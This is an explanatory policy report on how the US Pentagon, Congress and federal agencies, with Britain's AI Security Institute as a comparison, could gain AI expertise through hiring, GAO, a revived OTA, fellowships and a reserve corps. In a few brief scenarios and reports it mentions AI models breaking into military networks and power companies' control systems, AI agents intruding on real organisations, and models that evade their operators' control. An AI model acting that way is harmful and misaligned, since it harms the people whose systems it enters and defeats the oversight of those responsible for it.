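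Conflict-of-interest rules would also limit the unit's value in an AI emergency. If an OpenAI model had broken into a military network, the officer who knew the model best would have to stay out of the decision. The officers' 120 hours a year come to a little over two hours a week, which is enough to improve how the army buys software but not to follow what each new frontier model can do. Unless the army called them up for longer, it would still need full-time people for that.

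### Buying AI and judging it

A defence department needs people who can buy AI and people who can judge the threats it creates, two skills that are easy to confuse. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in satellite software, a buyer asks whether it works on classified networks, what it costs and whether it can repair the department's own satellites. An official judging the threat asks which satellites an enemy could now disable, how soon a rival state will have a similar model, and whether to act before the flaws are fixed. Answering these questions requires people who can test the model, intelligence analysts who know what rivals have, and officers who know how losing a satellite would affect an operation.

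The Pentagon has put more visible effort into buying and using AI. In summer 2025 the CDAO signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December the department opened a website, GenAI.mil, to give about three million people access to commercial AI models. Even its testing often serves this purpose. In a pilot project that the CDAO described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on medical tasks and found over 800 possible weaknesses or biases. The results are useful to a military hospital choosing software, but officials can learn little from them about what the same models would do for an enemy.

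Independent testing has meanwhile weakened. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons. The office did not specialise in frontier models, but its staff knew how to tell a commander that a system did not work as its maker had promised.

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, is the main exception. Its classified benchmarks and mathematicians make it one of the few government bodies anywhere that can judge a model's hacking abilities in detail. Its strength is in cybersecurity and cryptography, however, so the Pentagon depends more on CAISI, the Energy Department's laboratories and the developers to judge models that help someone design a biological weapon or that evade their operators' control.

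Officials may not be able to rely on an AI developer for help when the government is in a dispute with it. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, an official who wanted to ask its engineers about Mythos had to do so during a lawsuit. A buyer can switch suppliers, but an official who judges threats still has to understand the model because an enemy might be using it.

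## How could Congress get its own AI expertise?

Congress has fewer people to study any subject than it had thirty years ago, and few of them know much about AI. Committees employ 33 per cent fewer staff than in 1994, and support agencies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) employ 39 per cent fewer, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*. The House science committee, which approved the bill to write CAISSI into law, lost nearly 45 per cent of its staff between 1994 and 2016. Only 2 per cent of congressional staff have PhDs, according to a 2023 report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University.

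The AI industry has meanwhile hired many lobbyists. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who had worked on AI, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, though the count includes people who reported work on data centres or self-driving cars. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, about one for every two members of Congress.

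Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, but those sums cover all the companies' interests, not only AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them. Their spending is growing fast and reached $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

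Congressional staff often start work on AI with little guidance. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff tell him their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given no other direction. Staff usually search Google, read Wikipedia and the news, and then make "a flurry of cold calls and e-mails" to any expert they can reach, according to a former science staffer in the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*.

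### Accepting or rejecting what others say

In a crisis, Congress may not have time to cold-call outside experts. Suppose the administration asks for power to shut down any AI model for 90 days because its testers say a new model can black out a city. Without experts of their own, members could approve the request, reject it, or cut the 90 days to 30, much as they trimmed the Treasury's request in 2008. A specialist who worked for Congress could ask whether anyone was defending the network in the test, and whether the danger came from the model or from a tool the company had attached to it. If it came from the tool, a much narrower law might be enough.

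Companies' claims raise the same problem. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the border. In 2007 Congress received testimony that the fence would use "proven technology". The Brennan Center found that technical problems were already apparent that year but seem never to have come up in Congress's oversight. The government cancelled the project in 2011. An engineer on a committee's staff might have asked for the test results, though the department that ran the project also had engineers.

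### Does more staff mean less reliance on lobbyists?

The most direct evidence comes from state legislatures, many of which have part-time members and few staff. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used two datasets of ready-made bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business laws. Legislators were more likely to use the bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. So legislators with too few staff seem to rely more on outside groups, though their own views also matter.

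Research on Congress suggests that relying on such groups can mislead offices about what their constituents want. In 2016 Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Many aides were badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups tended to think their constituents were more conservative than they were. Only about 100 aides took part, roughly a tenth of those invited, and the study did not test whether more staff would have made these offices rely less on the groups.

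In another 2016 survey, which the Brennan Center cites, 81 per cent of senior staff called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had. Staff of both parties trust the support agencies, and even staff with the strongest ideological views trusted the agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared those views. This suggests that staff would use a new source of nonpartisan advice, though it doesn't show that they would see fewer lobbyists.

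The Brennan Center also cites a finding that bills using research language were 82 per cent more likely than others to become law. The research language may not explain all of that difference, because an office with enough good staff to write such a bill probably has other advantages, such as a senior member who knows how to get it passed.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when most of the government's technical experts answered to the president. Representative Chuck Mosher said in the debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by them. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, an archived description of the office's methods, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explain how a study was made:

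1. A committee chair asked for it, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA's director or its board could also propose one.
2. OTA staff checked that they had the resources, that they could give a useful answer, and that members of both parties were interested.
3. The board decided whether to go ahead. It had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the two chambers took turns to provide its chair.
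4. Staff and contractors did the research. An advisory panel of experts and affected groups met two or three times to criticise the work, but did not have to agree with it or with one another.
5. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release.
6. The committee received the report and every member of Congress received a summary. OTA then published it.

The reports described several policy options and their likely effects but recommended none, so members could use the same report to argue for different laws.

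OTA had about 200 people in its last years, including contractors and temporary staff. More than half of its researchers had PhDs, and it hired about 40 per cent of its researchers temporarily for particular studies. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. In 23 years it produced some 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

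### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 Republicans took control of the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut government. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, give three reasons why their leaders chose to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members resented some of its work, particularly on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and thought its staff leaned left. But the main reason was symbolic. Party leaders who wanted deep cuts elsewhere needed to show that they had cut Congress too. OTA took less than one per cent of the legislative budget and had few defenders outside the committees it served.

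The official argument was that OTA duplicated other bodies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort, praised its "good, solid professionals" but said that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same job. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the other agencies faced cuts too. GAO eventually took over much of the work, but it did not start its first technology assessment until 2002.

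OTA's studies also had a reputation for being slow. They took 18 months on average, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders pointed to its briefings, testimony and short memoranda, which were quicker. Representative Rush Holt said the reports were so timely that many were still useful in 2006. That does little to answer Walker's complaint, because a report can stay useful for years even if it came too late for the vote it was meant to inform.

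The charge of bias centred on the missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in 1984 that OTA's quality controls seemed as careful as GAO's, but accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan. OTA's director sent the disputed paper to three analysts, who praised it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. Holt, a physicist, later said OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

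Heritage worried most about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Any faster version of OTA would raise the same concern, because a memo that staff write overnight cannot go through the steps that made Republicans and Democrats willing to trust a full report. Republicans also had less influence than the balanced board suggests, because until 1995 every House committee chair who could request a study was a Democrat.

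### Could it help in an emergency?

An 18-month study can't help Congress with a decision it must make in two weeks. If Congress had ordered a study on AI and hacking when Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026, it would have arrived around October 2027. An office that had been studying the subject since 2024 would already have had staff who knew it well and could call the people on its panels. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did some of its best work this way. When Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act, OTA staff used models to show two committees what different versions of the law would do.

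Germany's parliament has had a similar office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and a parliamentary committee chooses its subjects, usually by agreement among the parties. The office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched, and Transformer counts Germany among the first countries to release such a study. So an office of this kind can work much faster than OTA did on average.

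At about the same time, in June 2023, GAO published an explainer on generative AI. It was only two pages long, but that may be all that most members have time to read. During the COVID-19 pandemic, GAO's technology team published an overview of coronaviruses on 3 March 2020. *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, an article by members of the team in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the overview as an example of speed. It came out six weeks after the first American case was detected and one day before the House passed its first emergency spending bill in response, so members had little time to ask questions before the vote.

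An adviser to Congress would also need access to the evidence. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. Federal agencies would have to give OTA information on request, which could include unpublished test reports from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The board could also issue subpoenas by majority vote, which would require at least one vote from each party because each holds six seats. But the law forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, which might stop it from testing AI models itself.

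### Four ways to get experts

| Option | Cost to Congress per year | In a fast emergency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive OTA | Perhaps $100 million at full size | Could brief members once it had staff, but would take years to build | A board with equal numbers from each party |
| Enlarge GAO's technology team | About $22 million for 100 more people | Already exists and gives informal advice | Nonpartisan, but exposed to GAO's disputes with the White House |
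| Hire committee specialists | About $9 million for 40 people | Quickest, because they already work with the members who decide | Answer to one party's leader on the committee |
| Host more fellows | Little, if someone else pays them | Quick if the right fellow is already there | Depends on the funder and the host office |

The OTA figure is an estimate Zach Graves gave Transformer. OTA's old budget would be worth about $45 million today, but Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost more. The GAO and committee figures are rough calculations from GAO's own costs. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), testimony by GAO's acting head, gives a 2026 personnel budget of about $736 million for 3,336 full-time posts, or about $221,000 each, though a good AI specialist might cost more.

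GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team grew from 49 people when it was set up in 2019 to 157 by August 2023. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 and had published 32 technology assessments by March 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Brown lists 44 finished or continuing assessments, eight of which have AI in the title, on subjects from medical diagnosis to cybersecurity. GAO can already ask federal agencies for their records, but it has no general right to examine a private company's model.

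Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who used to work at the Congressional Research Service, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The team is vulnerable because it depends on GAO. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half after it accused the White House of illegally withholding electric-vehicle money. Duffany (2025) reported in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* that GAO warned it would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress. The cut did not go through, but the team could have lost its funding over that dispute.

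GAO's capacity has shrunk anyway. Almost 200 employees left after the budget fight, and Brown told the House that new work might take longer to start, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. GAO reported over 1,100 instances of technical assistance in 2024 and just over 640 in the 2025 fiscal year, though it may not have counted them the same way.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years, direct it to recruit AI specialists and start a fellowship, and provide $13.4 million a year. At GAO's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 60 people, so the money makes sense only as an addition to what GAO already spends. The bill still needed sponsors in July. Another of the commission's drafts, the *Tech CONNECT Act* (2026), would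 create a science adviser for Congress whom either chamber could remove.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding a hub of about 100 people to the team. The hub would keep up long-term relationships with outside experts, screen them for conflicts of interest and organise them into standing councils. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration found that congressional staff would like a "standing roster of experts" in place of each office's own contact list, according to the American Institute of Physics. A hub would probably help more in an emergency than another set of long reports, because it would already have vetted the experts.

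Committee specialists would be the easiest experts for members to reach. They could help write a bill the same night they were asked and tell the chair privately that an argument was weak, which GAO staff would find harder. But each party on a committee hires its own staff, so the two sides' specialists could disagree, with nobody to judge between them. Committees could also lose their specialists. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, Republican committee staff will lose posts, perhaps including people who have just learned the subject. Others will leave for better pay, since companies would be glad to hire someone who understood both AI and Congress. Many lobbyists once worked for committees.

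Graves and Schuman would combine the first two options. GAO's team would do most of the studies, especially on federal programmes, and a smaller version of OTA would look for emerging problems and respond more nimbly. Having both would protect Congress against losing all its advice in one budget fight. For AI emergencies, though, the existing GAO team is the better place to start, since a new office would spend its first years hiring staff and earning trust.

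### Fellows whom somebody else pays

TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's foundation runs a programme for conservatives. A fellow works in the office like other staff and, for the length of the placement, can be an in-house expert that most offices could not otherwise afford.

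Critics object that fellows may bring their funders' outlook to Congress. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, the charitable organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared that its money would shift Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to licensing rules that might protect the leading companies. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

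Horizon replies that it takes no positions on policy and that its funders have no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. The offices decide which fellows to take and what work to give them. This is a good answer to the charge that funders direct the fellows, but a weaker one to the concern that fellows share a particular outlook. A programme whose founders worry about catastrophic risk will tend to attract applicants who share that worry, even without instructions. Industry money can have a similar effect.

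Concern about catastrophic risk also looks less like a donor's private interest than it did in 2023, now that AI agents have broken into real organisations' systems. But if most of the AI specialists in Congress came through one or two programmes, they might still all miss the same thing, as the Fed's economists did before 2008.

Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money instead of hiring experts itself. Thirty fellows at $120,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year, less than Meta spends on lobbying in two months. If Congress paid, it could choose the fellows through a process that both parties controlled, and keep the best ones. Until then, offices could disclose who pays each fellow and keep fellows away from matters that directly affect the funder.

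### Where the money stands

Congress had not settled its own budget for 2027 by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give GAO $611.9 million, about a quarter less than in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The committee voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to give GAO more money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

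On 12 November Senate Republicans published a draft bill that would give GAO $860 million, nearly 6 per cent more than in 2026 (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). GAO requested that amount, but rising costs would still force it to cut its workforce by about 4 per cent. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and members may leave some spending bills to the new Congress.

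GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. Republicans are trying to confirm one before they lose their majority in January. The head serves for 15 years and decides how much of GAO's budget goes to technology, so the appointment could affect Congress's AI expertise for longer than any spending bill would.

The election improves OTA's chances somewhat, because its recent supporters have mostly been Democrats. In 2019, the year Democrats last took control of the House, the chamber voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final law left the money out. In 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum, and Representative Mark Takano's office said it planned to reintroduce a bill on the subject, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). President Trump would still have to sign the spending bill, and Kosar notes that few members want to defend hiring when voters already think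 Congress has too many staff. At GAO's average cost per employee, $6 million would pay for about 27 people.

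## How can governments recruit AI specialists, in ordinary times and in an emergency?

A government with money for AI posts still has to find people who will take them. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues note in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) that top researchers at frontier AI companies can earn seven- or even eight-figure sums a year. The General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, had a top base salary of about $163,000 in 2025, plus supplements for expensive areas. A researcher earning $2 million would take a 90 per cent pay cut even at $200,000, which is roughly the most that the government's newest technology recruits get.

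No plausible pay rise would close that gap. Raising 50 evaluators' salaries from $200,000 to $400,000 would cost $10 million a year, as much as CAISSI's entire budget, and a leading company could still offer several times more. So governments mostly have to recruit people early in their careers, or people who want the work enough to accept lower pay.

### What direct hiring speeds up

An American agency normally has to score and rank the applicants for a job and give military veterans preference before a manager can choose one. Direct-hire authority lets it skip those steps in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST used this authority in a job notice for a technical specialist at CAISSI, then called CAISI, who would test American and foreign models, follow the progress of AI and brief officials.

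Under the notice, the manager can choose any applicant who meets the minimum qualifications. Applicants send a CV of at most two pages, and only experience counts, not degrees. This suits AI hiring because some very good researchers have no advanced degree.

The rest of the hiring process still applies. The recruit has to pass a drug test, and has to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that. They may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. For someone leaving a secure and well-paid job, that uncertainty may matter as much as the salary, especially since the White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's director within days.

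To benefit from the freedom to choose whom they hire, managers must also be able to recognise a good candidate. O'Brien and colleagues heard from experts that federal hiring teams are often short-staffed, and they doubt that those teams know enough about AI to assess applicants quickly.

### From the AI Talent Surge to the Tech Force

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. Its aims included helping agencies use AI and giving them the technical knowledge to regulate it, according to the White House's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). The drive hired around 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. A separate programme for people early in their careers, the US Digital Corps, took on 70 fellows in 2024.

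The hiring drive depended heavily on one president's order. Government Executive (2024) warned in July that the Republican promise to repeal the order could derail the hiring. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Much larger losses followed as the new administration cut the federal workforce. The General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house digital consultancy, and Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, said about 317,000 federal employees left their jobs in 2025. Some took payments to resign. The administration also dismissed thousands of probationary employees, a group that would have included many of the previous year's recruits.

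By mid-2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT jobs, according to official data in FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. That is 66 times as many people as the Talent Surge hired in its first year. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) put the loss at almost 20,000 technology workers, perhaps because it counted more kinds of job. Neither figure shows how many of those who left were AI specialists, and most were probably not.

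In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), led by Scott Kupor, launched the Tech Force to bring in 1,000 engineers and data specialists for two years each. Kupor hoped to have them as early as the end of March. By May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

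The delay occurred even though candidates were available. OPM tested and screened applicants centrally and gave agencies shared lists to hire from. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that these lists already held more than 700 people in April. But agencies were not used to hiring from someone else's list, and their personnel offices were unsure which of the usual rules applied. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that getting people started took a long time even after an agency had chosen them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud software, wrote publicly that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave.

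The Tech Force pays between $150,000 and $200,000, whereas the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows at $86,000. A person familiar with the Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its candidates lacked the usual experience for their grade. The person also wondered how their new colleagues would react. Still, the Tech Force has put 500 people to work in under a year, more than the Talent Surge did.

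Tech Force does much less for a minister or president who needs to understand a new frontier model. Its recruits mostly build software and analyse data, and OPM planned to have some of its own recruits look for fraud in health insurance. Those skills help the government use AI, but few people in their first job could tell a cabinet secretary that a company's safety test had missed the main danger. In August OPM also set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33 per cent of outside hires across the government (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). That may be good for an ageing workforce, but it will not produce many senior evaluators before the end of the decade.

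The administration has returned to some of the recruiting methods it inherited. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, pointed out that Biden's officials had also used Kupor's strategies of job sites for students, shared vacancies and technology programmes. In between, the government lost at least a year, as well as people who already knew how an agency worked.

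### How Britain fills its institute

The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its job adverts show that the institute reaches such figures by adding a large technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. This is generous for the British civil service, but no more than the best-paid Tech Force recruits get, and many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions.

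So salary alone can't explain why Britain has built a stronger team. One difference is the budget. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, eight or nine times CAISSI's, depending on the exchange rate. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, CAISSI's budget would cover 40 and leave nothing for computing.

The work itself probably attracts people too. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. A specialist who joins can therefore expect to test the newest models and to have someone influential read the results. CAISSI could also offer specialists the chance to test the newest models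 in 2026, but by August it had stopped publishing its test reports.

Britain can also recruit from abroad more easily than the United States can. A 25-year-old American, Xander Davies, leads the institute's team that simulates attacks. The American government rarely hires foreigners and does not give them security clearances, although people without US citizenship received 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

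The institute has its own conflicts of interest to manage. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026, so selling was expensive. Few governments could count on many recruits to do the same.

The British government promised the institute another £120 million in its October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute still has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models, so it can be short of evidence even when it is well staffed.

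### Three ways to bring in an outsider quickly

Permanent staff will not cover every emergency, because a government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries. In a report from the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, O'Brien and colleagues identify three legal routes worth using that could bring outsiders into the American government for days or weeks.

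| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in that job | The government, the employer or both | Excludes for-profit companies; two years, renewable once |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer, or none | The government, up to about $163,000 a year (2025), or the employer if the expert waives federal pay | No work that regular staff do, and no filling in for absent staff |
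| Schedule A appointment for a "critical hiring need" | People from any employer, or none | The government | 30 days, renewable once |

Secondments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are the cheapest for the government, because a university can keep paying its researcher and a charity can reimburse the university. The researcher may lead a project but not supervise federal employees. Lawyers for both sides must agree on the terms of each secondment, and either side can end it at any time. A university that agreed in ordinary times to lend a security researcher could therefore back out in an emergency.

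Agencies can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, and an expert who works only when called can remain appointed indefinitely. But these appointees are barred from doing regular employees' work, so an agency whose three AI evaluators can't keep up may not be able to add a fourth this way, though an agency with none can bring one in.

Schedule A is a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules. The exception for critical needs is the most useful in an emergency because it lets an outsider do the same work as regular staff. Another lets agencies employ university teachers for up to 130 working days a year. The Office of Personnel Management can create new exceptions without asking Congress, so the administration could write one for AI emergencies at any time.

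O'Brien and colleagues conclude that even these fast routes routinely take three to six months. The evidence is firmest for secondments, where the figure comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal hiring. It is weaker for expert appointments, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be quite quick, and for the critical-need exception, which they think an agency might be able to use in days or a couple of weeks. The Tech Force's record suggests that hiring normally takes months, but its managers were filling two-year jobs and were not responding to an emergency.

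### Clearances and conflicts of interest

Getting a security clearance can take longer than the appointment lasts. Clearance for Secret material typically takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. Agencies also have different rules on past drug use, and some accept almost none, which rules out part of the workforce in places such as San Francisco.

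Conflicts of interest are harder to solve by hiring more investigators. One criminal law forbids outside pay for government work. Another bars government employees, and the army's part-time technology executives, from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in shares or options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), so both laws affect nearly everyone a government might want to hire.

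The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion written for the Tech Force in March, eased the problem of outside pay. It concluded that company employees on unpaid leave can keep receiving shares that their employer awarded them before they joined the government, because the shares reward earlier work. For example, an engineer whose $600,000 award arrives in 12 equal quarterly instalments would receive $200,000 in shares during a year in government, as much as the top Tech Force salary. OPM had argued that making recruits forfeit such awards would be unworkable.

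The opinion has limits that matter for AI. It assumes a large listed company with standard pay practices and does not address start-ups. The company should also make the award before nominating the employee, so it could not safely offer a special bonus to someone who agreed to join the government. Most importantly, the department assumed that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their own company.

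Ethics lawyers doubt that borrowed staff can easily avoid conflicts of interest. The Tech Force planned to borrow more than 100 managers from companies including OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Palantir. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that advising on AI while holding AI shares "would have been a no-go" there. An engineer who repairs a benefits website can avoid their employer's business more easily than an expert borrowed to explain their employer's AI model.

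A temporary status called special government employee helps a little with recruitment. It lets people who expect to serve no more than 130 days in a year keep their company salary while they serve. The ban on working on matters that affect their own finances still applies in full.

### A researcher needed within a week

Suppose that on a Monday an AI agent gets into the control systems of several power companies, and the Energy Department wants help from a researcher at the company that built the underlying model. The researcher is an American citizen without a security clearance, and the company is willing to lend them. The researcher holds options to buy 20,000 of the company's shares at $50 each. The shares are worth $200 each, so the options are worth $3 million.

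The US government cannot use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to second an AI researcher from a for-profit company. The researcher could become eligible by resigning and joining a university, but would have to work there for 90 days first, which is too long in an emergency.

An expert appointment gets further. The department's lawyers spend a day or two checking whether its own staff already do this work. Its laboratories have people who test AI models, so the lawyers narrow the job to explaining how this model behaves and what its logs mean. The researcher waives federal pay and stays on the company's payroll. The ethics office then reviews the researcher's stock options, because the investigation will help to decide whether the model or the customer's careless set-up was at fault. If a finding against the model cut the share price by 10 per cent, the researcher would lose $400,000, about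 30 times the maximum monthly federal pay for a consultant. The appointment stops there unless an official grants a waiver.

A Schedule A appointment for a critical need would let the researcher work alongside the department's own testers, and the paperwork might be ready by Friday. But the same $3 million would block the appointment. Even with a waiver, the researcher could not get a full clearance by the following Monday, so they could read the power companies' unclassified logs but not the intelligence on who might be behind the attack.

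The conflict-of-interest rule seems right in this case. The department needs the researcher's knowledge, but it should not want them to judge their own employer. It can get the facts without appointing anyone by asking the company to put the researcher on a call. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers in November 2026 did not have to become federal employees to give a useful answer. Surge hiring is worthwhile mainly when the work involves secrets or access to the government's own systems, or when officials need advice from someone who owes them loyalty.

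The rules do more harm when they delay someone better placed to judge. A university researcher with no shares would easily pass the ethics check and would suit a secondment, but would still wait months for a clearance. A researcher from a rival company could use either of the other routes. An ethics lawyer would then have to decide whether an official finding against a competitor would predictably raise the value of the researcher's own shares, and might conclude that it would not.

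### Would a reserve corps work?

O'Brien and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, which would recruit, clear and train specialists before an emergency. Its members would keep their normal jobs and serve as special government employees when called. In the example, this removes the wait for a clearance and most of the paperwork, but not the options.

The government would pay reservists while they served, either at ordinary federal rates or at a higher rate if Congress allowed it, and their employers could top that up. The cost would be modest. Ten days of exercises a year for 200 reservists, at about $630 a day each, would cost roughly $1.3 million. New Top Secret clearances start at just over $5,000 each, or about $1 million for the whole group. By comparison, hiring 200 permanent specialists at $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year in salaries alone. The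 reserve would also need an office to run it and exercises good enough that busy people would attend.

A reservist with a conflict of interest could still face prosecution for working on the wrong matter, and the agency's ethics officials would still have to approve the assignment. But they could settle much of this in advance by recording each reservist's holdings and the companies whose incidents that person must avoid. If a reserve had 60 people, with ten from each of four AI companies and 20 from universities and nonprofits, 50 would be available in an emergency caused by one company's model. Only 20 would be available if the government were considering a measure that would affect all four companies, such as a pause on releases. A reserve drawn almost entirely from companies, where most of the expertise is, could have almost no one available for the biggest decision.

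Companies may well be unwilling to release people in an emergency. A company whose model had caused harm would want to keep its best engineers, although it might lend a few to show that it was helping. Other companies would be checking whether they had the same flaw. In October 2026, after AI models found critical flaws in the widely used programming language PHP, governments and companies around the world shut down websites while they protected themselves, according to The Straits Times. A government that called up security engineers then would have taken them from employers that needed them just as much.

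O'Brien and colleagues propose giving reservists job protections like those in the military reserves. Companies could not punish employees for serving, but they could still discourage them from joining, and an ambitious researcher might not want to miss the month before a big release. The government could reduce the problem by calling up only a few people from each employer. It could also first recruit people who have just left public service. Former CAISSI evaluators would be obvious choices because they would already know whom to contact in government, and a security clearance is generally easier to revive if it has been out of use for less than two years.

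Where the reserve is housed also affects who would join. The Department of Homeland Security already runs a volunteer surge force for disasters, but several researchers at AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they would be less likely to work for that department. A reserve in the White House would have more prestige but be less permanent. NIST understands the field best, but its AI centre, CAISI, is so small that it could hardly run a reserve in addition to its own tests.

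### Contracts that wait for an emergency

A government can also agree on terms with a supplier in advance and place an order when it needs help, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency already does for disasters. Setting up a framework contract of this kind for AI security would take several months or more, and experts told O'Brien and colleagues that each order under it would still take weeks, or at worst a month or two. That is too slow if the Energy Department needs a researcher by Monday. Keeping particular people on retainer and clearing them beforehand could be fast enough.

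The government would pay the company for being available as well as for the work. This gives the company a firmer duty to send someone than a voluntary reserve would, but the company might send whoever it could best spare. A contract that names individuals prevents this only until they change jobs, as AI researchers often do.

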